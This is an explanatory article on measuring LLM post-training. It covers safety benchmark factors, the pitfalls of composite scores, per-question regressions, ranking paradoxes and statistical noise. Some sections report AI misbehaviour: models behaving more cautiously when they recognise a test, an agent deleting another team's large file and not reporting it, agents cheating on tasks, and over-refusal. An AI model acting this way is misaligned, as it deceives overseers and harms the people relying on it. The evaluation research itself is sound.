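Here θ is the model's level of the trait that the benchmark measures, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3.

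They estimated θ for each model on each benchmark and looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the differences. This part used the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What a high level means |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | the model refuses more, whether or not the request is harmful |
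| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | the model avoids common falsehoods and does well on one refusal test |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | the model does well on a general refusal test and on health questions where context matters |

OR-Bench-Hard measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily models refused.

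A plain average over the eight benchmarks would be hard to interpret. Five of them reward refusing harmful requests and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, is dedicated to measuring over-refusal, so a developer could raise the average by making the model refuse indiscriminately.

The factor names are the researchers' interpretations, and one of their statistical checks supported two factors instead of three. The third factor may partly reflect how answers were scored, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set that are scored by searching for fixed phrases instead of using a trained judge. The evidence that strictness and truthfulness are separate is stronger.

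The same method allows frequent testing with fewer questions. Three sets of 25 well-chosen questions, less than 2% of the total, were enough to estimate the three factors on models left out of the calibration. Careful selection matters most for very short tests. With 50 questions from a single benchmark, a random sample was at least as good as an adaptive test for five of the eight benchmarks. A developer could run such a short test at many checkpoints but would still need the full suite at the end of each stage, as with capability tests.

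### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the model behaving the same way outside testing. Many safety prompts are easy to recognise as tests, because real users rarely ask bluntly for help with a crime and give no context. A model that recognises them may respond more carefully than it otherwise would. Further training can increase this difference if it rewards good behaviour mainly on prompts that look like tests.

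Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated the problem by telling models, in the system prompt, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the models were cautious only about one category of harm or only after a certain phrase. These models behaved in unlikely ways, such as refusing subtly harmful requests but complying with obviously harmful ones. A statistical check for such patterns detected 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those that depended on a phrase, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.

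When the models were more cautious on every question, the check caught only 35% of runs, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Comparing each model's score with its own earlier score caught 84%.

That comparison works for a model that is supposed to stay the same, but it is much less useful after a training stage, when the developer hopes the score will change. A jump in refusals could mean that safety training worked or that the model learned to recognize a test. The experiment also used models that followed an instruction to be cautious, and a model trained to hide the difference might be harder to detect.

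A more direct approach is to make the test resemble real use, as OpenAI has done with what it calls production evaluations. OpenAI takes past conversations with real users, removes identifying details and cuts each one off before the assistant's reply. The new model writes its own reply, and a judge model checks it for bad behaviour. Because the prompts came from real users, they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. The results also show roughly how often a problem would occur in use, which a collection of extreme prompts can't show.

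If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 replies, a developer needs to check about 300,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers therefore still need tests written for specific dangers to find harms that are rare but severe.

Users in the old conversations were also responding to the old model's replies, and might have written different messages to the new one. Agents are harder to test this way because a new model may call a tool that the old one never used, and the record contains no result for that call. The developer then has to simulate the tool or give the agent a safe copy of the real system.

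Many developers also train on real conversations, so these aren't automatically held out either. A safer plan is to set some aside before training begins, or to collect new ones after the training data is final.

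## What does a single score hide?

A single score hides which skills improved and which got worse, and the number depends on how much weight each test gets. It can still rank models well, because models that do well on one capability test usually do well on others. But that pattern comes from comparing different models, and it is a poor guide to how a training stage changed any one model.

### One average, taken apart

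The last training stage of Tülu 3 rewarded correct maths answers and precise instruction-following. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 64.4 to 64.8. Twelve results make up that average:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 84.3 | 87.6 | +3.3 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 33.5 | 34.5 | +1.0 |
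| HumanEval+ (code) | 78.6 | 79.2 | +0.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.8 | 66.0 | +0.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 62.5 | 62.6 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 83.9 | 83.9 | 0.0 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 29.3 | 29.1 | −0.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.7 | 68.2 | −0.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.1 | 55.0 | −1.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |

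The changes across the 12 tests add up to 4.7 points, which gives the average rise of 0.4. The two maths tests contributed 5.0 points, so the other ten scores fell by a combined 0.3 points.

The average gives every result the same weight, but a developer may not value them equally. If the two maths tests count double, the average rises by 0.7 points. If safety counts double, it rises by only 0.2. If safety counts four times as much as each other result, the average falls very slightly, and a developer with those priorities would judge that the stage had made the model worse.

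The way tests are grouped affects the average, even if no one chooses weights. Tülu 3 counts its two maths tests separately but combines its six safety tests into one score. Counting those six separately would give 17 scores and lower the average by about 0.25 points, without any change in the model's answers.

Averaging twice also hides large losses. In this stage, the score on the Do-Anything-Now safety test fell 7.7 points, but this lowered the safety average by only about 1.3 points and the overall average by about 0.1.

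### Gains and losses on individual questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it can rise even when the model becomes less reliable on many of them. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured this for three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each of 900 public questions 50 times: 500 on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 olympiad maths problems (Omni-MATH hard) and 300 prompts with precise instructions (IFBench).

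Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably improved or regressed if its success rate differed between the two models by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they randomly shuffled the results between the models, they found no reliable changes.

| Update | Test | Change in score (points) | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
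| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
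| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both improvements and regressions. In the first update, for example, GPT-5.5 became reliably better on 34 IFBench prompts and reliably worse on 25. Its score rose by 1.9 points, but a company whose work resembled those 25 prompts would have been worse off after the update.

The gains were also uneven across levels of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA overall, but 8.4 points higher on the questions the benchmark labels easy and only 0.1 points higher on those it labels hard.

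Some of the losses depended on how strict the grader was. IFBench has a strict grader and a loose one that ignores certain formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. The newer model followed the instructions about as well but made more formatting mistakes. Those mistakes could break a program that processes the model's output, though a person might not notice them.

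Accuracy scores also leave out how many tokens a model uses. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 per olympiad problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more than GPT-5.5 per IFBench prompt. Average usage can mislead too. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July 2026 that the team had focused on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases where usage was much higher.

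These percentages are probably higher than a typical user would see. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where the models often got the same question right in some attempts and wrong in others, because questions that a model always or never solves reveal little. They rejected MMLU-Pro and IFEval for that reason. They also compared finished products from one company, so the results don't show which training stages caused the regressions.

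Finding such regressions takes many repeated runs. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons. When they picked one answer at random from each model, only 87 of these showed up as a right answer turning into a wrong one, and in 10 the newer model appeared to have improved.

### Can a developer predict the regressions?

If a developer could tell which questions a new model was likely to answer worse than the old one, it could send those questions to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

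They tested signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the change in an answer's probability between the old model and the new one. To measure how well a signal worked, they paired questions on which the new model had regressed with questions on which it hadn't, and checked how often the signal gave the regressed question a higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time.

Low confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, it picked out the regression 82–85% of the time, but only when Sheng and Lu looked just at questions the old model had answered correctly. A developer can't make that selection for new questions from users, since it doesn't know the right answers. Without it, the figure fell to 59–63%. (Low confidence is also common on questions that both models get wrong, which aren't regressions.)

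For code and harder maths, changes in probability between the two models helped more often, but no signal worked best for every task and every update. Combining several signals usually did no better than using the best one alone.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This fixed some regressions but lost some answers that only the new model got right. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. For now, a developer that wants to know which answers got worse has to test both models on questions with known answers.

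### How to make one score out of many

A composite score is one number made by combining results from several benchmarks. The simplest method is a plain average, but it gives more influence to tests on which models differ widely. Developers can rescale the scores first, or use only each model's rank on each test. The choice can decide which model comes first, as in this invented example:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Safety | Plain average | Rescaled average | Average rank |
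|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 70 | 80 | **80.7** | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 50 | 74 | 83 | 69.0 | 0.67 | **1.67** |
| C | 85 | 73 | 82 | 80.0 | **0.75** | 2.00 |

Model A wins on the plain average because maths scores vary by 42 points and safety scores by only 3. Rescaling sets the worst score on each test to 0 and the best to 1, so those 3 points of safety count as much as the 42 points of maths, and model C wins. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so model B gets the best average rank by coming first on two of the three tests, despite its very poor maths score.

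None of the three methods is wrong. A plain average makes sense if a point is worth the same on every test, which is rarely true. Rescaling makes sense if the gap between the best and worst models' scores matters equally on every test, but one very bad model can widen that gap and shrink the rescaled differences between the others.

Item response theory, the method from human exams that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to safety benchmarks, estimates the weights from the data. If every model answers the same questions, the standard version ranks them by a weighted average that gives more weight to questions that separate models more sharply. Suppose one model scores 80 and 60 on two tests of equal length, and another scores 60 and 70. The first model leads on the plain average, 70 to 65. If the questions in the second test separate models three times as sharply, they get three times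 the weight, and the second model leads 67.5 to 65.

The method can also compare models that were given different tests, provided enough of the tests overlap. The research institute Epoch AI uses this kind of method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index can include both old models and new ones that score nearly full marks on the old tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score even if it is very good in its own field.

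A developer can use the index to say which of two models is ahead, but a five-point gain at one end of the scale may not be the same improvement as a five-point gain at the other, because the statistical model determines the size of the intervals. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

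### Benchmarks as elections

Combining test results resembles counting votes, with the models as candidates and each test's ranking of them as a ballot. Social choice theory is the study of such problems. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no voting rule based on rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on how voters rank a third.

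Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, proved a version of the theorem for benchmarks that use rankings. They give an example with nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, S, then joins:

| Number of tests | Order without S | Order with S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
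| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Many leaderboards count how often each model beats another. Without S, P and Q tie on 10 wins each and R has 7. With S, Q has 19 wins, P has 16 and R has 9, so Q now leads. P and Q have kept the same order on every test. Q pulls ahead only because it beats S on all nine tests and P beats it on six. (The paper prints 17 for P's total, but the orders it lists add up to 16.)

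Plain averages avoid this problem because adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But they are sensitive to changes in scale that should not matter. Suppose two models score 90 and 70 on a test with four options, and someone replaces half of the answer key with random letters. The scores become 57.5 and 47.5. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, so the test contributes half as much to the difference between their averages.

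Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move models in the rankings of 18 existing benchmark suites. They also measured each suite's diversity, meaning how much the models' rankings differed from test to test. More diverse suites had less stable rankings. A suite made of copies of one test would be perfectly stable but would measure only one thing. A suite of tests that rank models at random would be as diverse as possible, but its combined ranking would be meaningless. None of the 18 suites offered a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a simple mixture of these two extremes.

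A developer needs a diverse set of tests to notice when post-training improves one skill while weakening another. But the more diverse the tests, the more the overall ranking depends on arbitrary choices.

The problem gets worse when the scores include speed or cost. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They gave each measure one vote and put one model above another if most measures favoured it. These are three of the models on formal logic:

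| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so there is no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding one more model could reverse the order of two others.

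They also identify conditions under which majority voting always gives a consistent order. One is that the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. A consistent ranking is therefore often possible, and a developer can check whether it is before relying on one. The developer also doesn't have to give answer length the same vote as accuracy.

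If a developer ranks three or more checkpoints by average rank, deleting a bad one can change which comes first. This problem doesn't arise with only two checkpoints, but a training run may produce dozens.

### The case for one number

Despite these problems, one number often works well, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order.) Even benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68.

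Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines these correlations using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which came from 39 benchmarks at the time. The weights Epoch lists for it are all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an overall average. A model that scores high on this component will probably do well on a science, coding or maths test it hasn't taken yet.

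This is a strong argument for using a composite to compare the general capability of many models. A composite depends less on luck than any single test, and makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the benchmark on which its model happened to win.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and completing office tasks, but relatively weak at understanding images and at the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness".

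Epoch suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths.

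In a deep world, a developer doing post-training could treat a higher score on a few tests as good evidence of improvement elsewhere, but in a contingent one they would have to check each skill.

How much variation the first component explains also depends on whether researchers use benchmark scores or individual task results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of agent benchmarks, found that the first component explained 67.1% of the variation between 16 systems when it used one score per benchmark, but only 32.0% when it used the results on individual tasks. Some of that drop is noise, because the result of one task varies much more than an average over many. The rest reflects real differences in which tasks each system can do.

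*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) used a related method on 60 models and 44 tasks and settled on eight factors, including long-document comprehension, instruction-following and graduate-level reasoning. That number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors, so it isn't a count of the skills language models have. But the factors did separate models that a single rating could not. Two models with arena ratings of 1,322 and 1,316, close enough that each would win about half of their comparisons, had clearly different strengths across the eight factors.

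### Why the correlations don't settle what training did

The correlations come from models that differ in size, age and training data. Larger and newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes scores rise together even if the skills have little influence on one another. In the same way, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but teaching a child more words doesn't affect their height.

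Two skills can be strongly correlated across models and still move in opposite directions when one model is trained further. Suppose general ability makes scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each skill also varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between two skills is then 400 / (400 + 16), or 0.96. But a short training stage may leave a model's general ability almost unchanged, in which case most of the change in its scores is specific to each skill.

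Tülu 3 shows both patterns. The finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 to 19.3 points higher than the finished 8-billion-parameter model on each of the twelve results in the average. But during the smaller model's last training stage, seven results rose and four fell. From the size comparison alone, a reader would have expected maths and safety to improve together. Narrow training can make skills diverge much further, as it did in the single-task fine-tuning experiments by Chen and colleagues.

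Epoch acknowledges that the range of models affects its correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Correlations between benchmarks that cover only a few months of releases may be much weaker. For its component analysis, Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the shared pattern look stronger.

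Scores on different tests can also move together during training. For example, a stage that teaches a model to finish its answers in the expected format can raise scores on many tests at once. A developer can check for this by calculating how much each test score changes at each stage of its own training runs. If the scores move together across many runs, a smaller set of tests may be enough for choosing between checkpoints.

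### Safety as a separate dimension

The general factor in Epoch's analysis comes from capability benchmarks. Once safety tests are included, one factor is no longer enough even for comparing different models. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. The method extends item response theory by giving each model several abilities and allowing each question to depend on more than one of them.

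Ai2 did not tell the program which benchmarks were meant to measure safety. It found two main dimensions anyway, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety, and it found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. The table shows how strongly some benchmarks correlate with each. (A fitted dimension can point either way, so the table reverses Ai2's safety figures to make positive numbers mean safer.)

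| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | safety | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

A model's MMLU-Pro score is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse the disguised requests in Do-Anything-Now. A developer that averaged the scores from the two tests could raise the average by improving one and neglecting the other.

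Benchmark names aren't reliable guides to what the tests measure, either. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. One question involves a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and answering it requires keeping track of who did what. Weak models may fail such questions because they lose track of these details rather than because they rely on stereotypes. WMDP gives credit for lacking dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biology and chemistry, so models that reason better tend to score worse. A safety average that includes both could rise or fall after training that had nothing to do with safety.

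Questions within one benchmark can measure different things. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts depended mostly on the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless prompts, which test for over-refusal, depended more on reasoning. This is another reason to report the two scores separately.

BenchMIRT covers only models released by March 2025, and a different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Ten of its 16 benchmarks measure safety, so a safety dimension was likely to be prominent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed only safety benchmarks and found that strictness and truthfulness were separate, so safety isn't one trait either. Like Epoch's analysis, BenchMIRT compares different models, so it can't show how reasoning and safety change within one training run.

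Ai2 also reports that a benchmark's plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by how well they would do on questions left out at random. But BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would get a particular question right. It was correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a prediction based on the model's overall score on the benchmark. So a plain average can be better for choosing the top model but worse for predicting which questions that model will get wrong.

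### Two models with the same capability score

In November 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on its index. In December, the security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs when working as an agent on ordinary tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%.

The test covers 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A company choosing between two equally capable models for unsupervised work would want to know how often each does this kind of thing, which a capability index doesn't measure.

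Both rates are low compared with the worst in the test, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cheating rate is also a single score, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The gap of 3.3 points could come from just one scenario, if one model cheated in about four-fifths of its runs there, the other never did, and the two behaved identically in the rest. A buyer would need the results for each scenario to know whether Claude Fable 5.2's cheating is spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few. The comparison also doesn't show which training stage caused the difference, since the models come from different companies.

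Cheating can distort the capability score as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

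## When is a difference between two checkpoints real?

A difference between two checkpoints is real if it is too large to be luck and only the model changed between the two tests. A developer runs both checkpoints on the same questions through the same harness to make sure only the model changed. Ruling out luck takes statistics, which published comparisons often leave out.

### Why a change is easier to trust than a score

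A score reflects the benchmark's faults as well as the model's ability. Suppose a maths test has 1,000 questions, and wrong answer keys and grading bugs cause the same 70 correct answers to be marked wrong for every model. One checkpoint solves 770 problems and scores 70%. After another training stage, the model solves 790 and scores 72%. Both scores are 7 points too low, but the delta (the change between them) is correct at 2 points. Since the questions, prompts and grader stayed the same, those 2 points must come from training or from luck.

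Harness errors cancel in the delta only if they affect both checkpoints equally. Training can change how well a model suits the harness, and part of the harness's error then ends up in the delta. This happened with the MMLU harness that made a chat-tuned model score close to chance. A delta also can't show whether a model is good enough to release.

### How much the harness alone can move a score

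Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. Anthropic ran the same Claude model through the same harness and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and the score didn't reliably change. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it had failed before, for example by installing large software packages. A strict limit therefore favours agents that write efficient code, and a generous one favours agents that use resource-intensive tools. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than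 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

Time limits matter too. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 with limits three to five times as long. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers asked the makers of one agent, OB-1, to resubmit their scores under the correct limits. (OB-1 still came first.)

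Another of Lambert's cases, originally described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, is a set of bugs in the software that runs the model. On the developer's own service, Kimi K2 made nearly 1,300 valid tool calls in a test of 4,000 requests. An engineer then ran the downloadable version on vLLM, a popular open-source engine, and got 218. The engine had left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, so K2 often just continued the user's text. The engine also garbled some earlier messages and discarded tool calls whose labels were in a slightly different format.

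After the fixes, K2 made about 1,000 valid calls. Lambert's slide puts the final tool-call success rate at 99.9%, but in the original account that figure is the share of requests that finished without an error. Only 76% of the tool calls were valid.

The largest harness effect in the lecture comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents in unfamiliar game-like environments. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one. In another, it scored 0% both ways, according to the benchmark's technical report. Because the effect varies between environments, adding a fixed number of points can't correct for a harness.

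This makes it risky to compare scores from different companies. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that companies published with their new models in early September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, an agent benchmark, in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's, so neither company's setup consistently produced higher scores.

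Simple question-and-answer tests have smaller versions of the same problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran identical tests on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. When they switched evaluation frameworks, one model's score fell from 22.2 to 17.7 and another's stayed at 26.6. Chance may explain some of this variation, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

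The questions also have to stay the same. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, after which agents could solve several that none had solved before. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later adjusted the time and memory for its tasks and removed those that had become too easy. A developer who tested one checkpoint on the old version and the next on the new one would measure the effect of the update along with that of the training. If any part of the test changes, the developer has to rerun the old checkpoint on the new version.

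### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the term "prediction noise" for the random variation that comes from sampling a model's answers. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model can answer exactly half of the thousands of possible questions in a subject. On a random 100 of them, it will typically score between 45 and 55, even if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Running the test again can't reveal this noise, because the questions are the same each time.

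The example of 20 equally good checkpoints used the standard deviation that Ai2 measured for IFEval while building Olmo 3. Lambert also gives the figures for other benchmarks. Two results for an unchanged model would differ by no more than the amount in the last column 95% of the time.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation (points) | Gap between two results, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | up to 4.1 |
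| IFEval | 0.88 | up to 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | up to 1.6 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 runs | 0.54 | up to 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | 0.29 | up to 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | up to 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | up to 0.6 |

A 2-point gain on MATH would be well outside this range, but a 2-point gain on GPQA could easily be luck. These figures include only the variation from sampling answers, so they understate the uncertainty about how the model would do on new questions.

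Averaging several runs divides the standard deviation due to prediction noise by the square root of the number of runs. Averaging four runs of GPQA would reduce its standard deviation from 1.48 to 0.74. LiveCodeBench was one of the noisier tests until Ai2 began averaging ten runs. The standard deviation of that average is 0.29, which implies about 0.9 for a single run.

More runs do nothing about data noise, so the benefit levels off. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for a test with n questions and K answers to each:

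variance of the score = (variance between questions + sampling variance / K) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, randomness in the model's answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance in its score. Sampling two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

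Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, to reduce noise with less computation. In a true/false version of the same example, a model at temperature zero is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is the same as for one ordinary answer per question, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The developer has also tested the model at a setting that users may not have.

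### The standard error of a difference

The standard error of a score estimates how much the score would vary if the developer repeated the test with new questions of the same kind. For questions marked right or wrong, with p as the share of correct answers, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Take the two checkpoints that scored 70% and 72% on 1,000 questions. Their standard errors are 1.45 and 1.42 points. If all the developer has is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

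√(1.45² + 1.42²) ≈ 2.0 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured difference, from −2 to +6 points, so the training may have helped or done some harm.

But both checkpoints answered the same questions, and most of the questions that were hard for one were hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each question separately. Suppose the new checkpoint gained 50 questions that the old one got wrong, and lost 30 that the old one got right. The other 920 results are the same. With b questions gained and c lost, the paired standard error is

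SE = √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n)

This comes to about 0.9 points. The interval now runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the gain stands out from the noise.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, excludes the 920 questions whose results did not change. If training had made no real difference, each of the 80 others would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then happen about 3% of the time.

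The standard error depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the new checkpoint had gained 110 correct answers and lost 90, the scores would still be 70% and 72%, but the standard error would be 1.4 points and the gain could be luck. Developers therefore need to save the result for every question. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a tool for testing models during development, compares two checkpoints' answers question by question.

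Pairing can't make up for a very small test. BigCodeBench-Hard, a version of BigCodeBench, has only 148 problems, and the smaller Tülu 3 model's score on it fell from 11.5 to 7.4, or from about 17 correct answers to 11. The unpaired standard error is 3.4 points, nearly as large as the 4.1-point fall. The two scores don't show how many problems changed. If the model lost six correct answers and gained none, a result that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost seven and gained one, the chance would be about 7%.

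Pairing can detect smaller differences when each model answers every problem many times. HumanEval has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates that two separate scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap at most 5% of the time. Pairing the problems reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

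The benefit is greatest for closely related checkpoints, which tend to fail the same questions. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified. Data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise, and averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a DROP score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

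### The smallest change a test can detect

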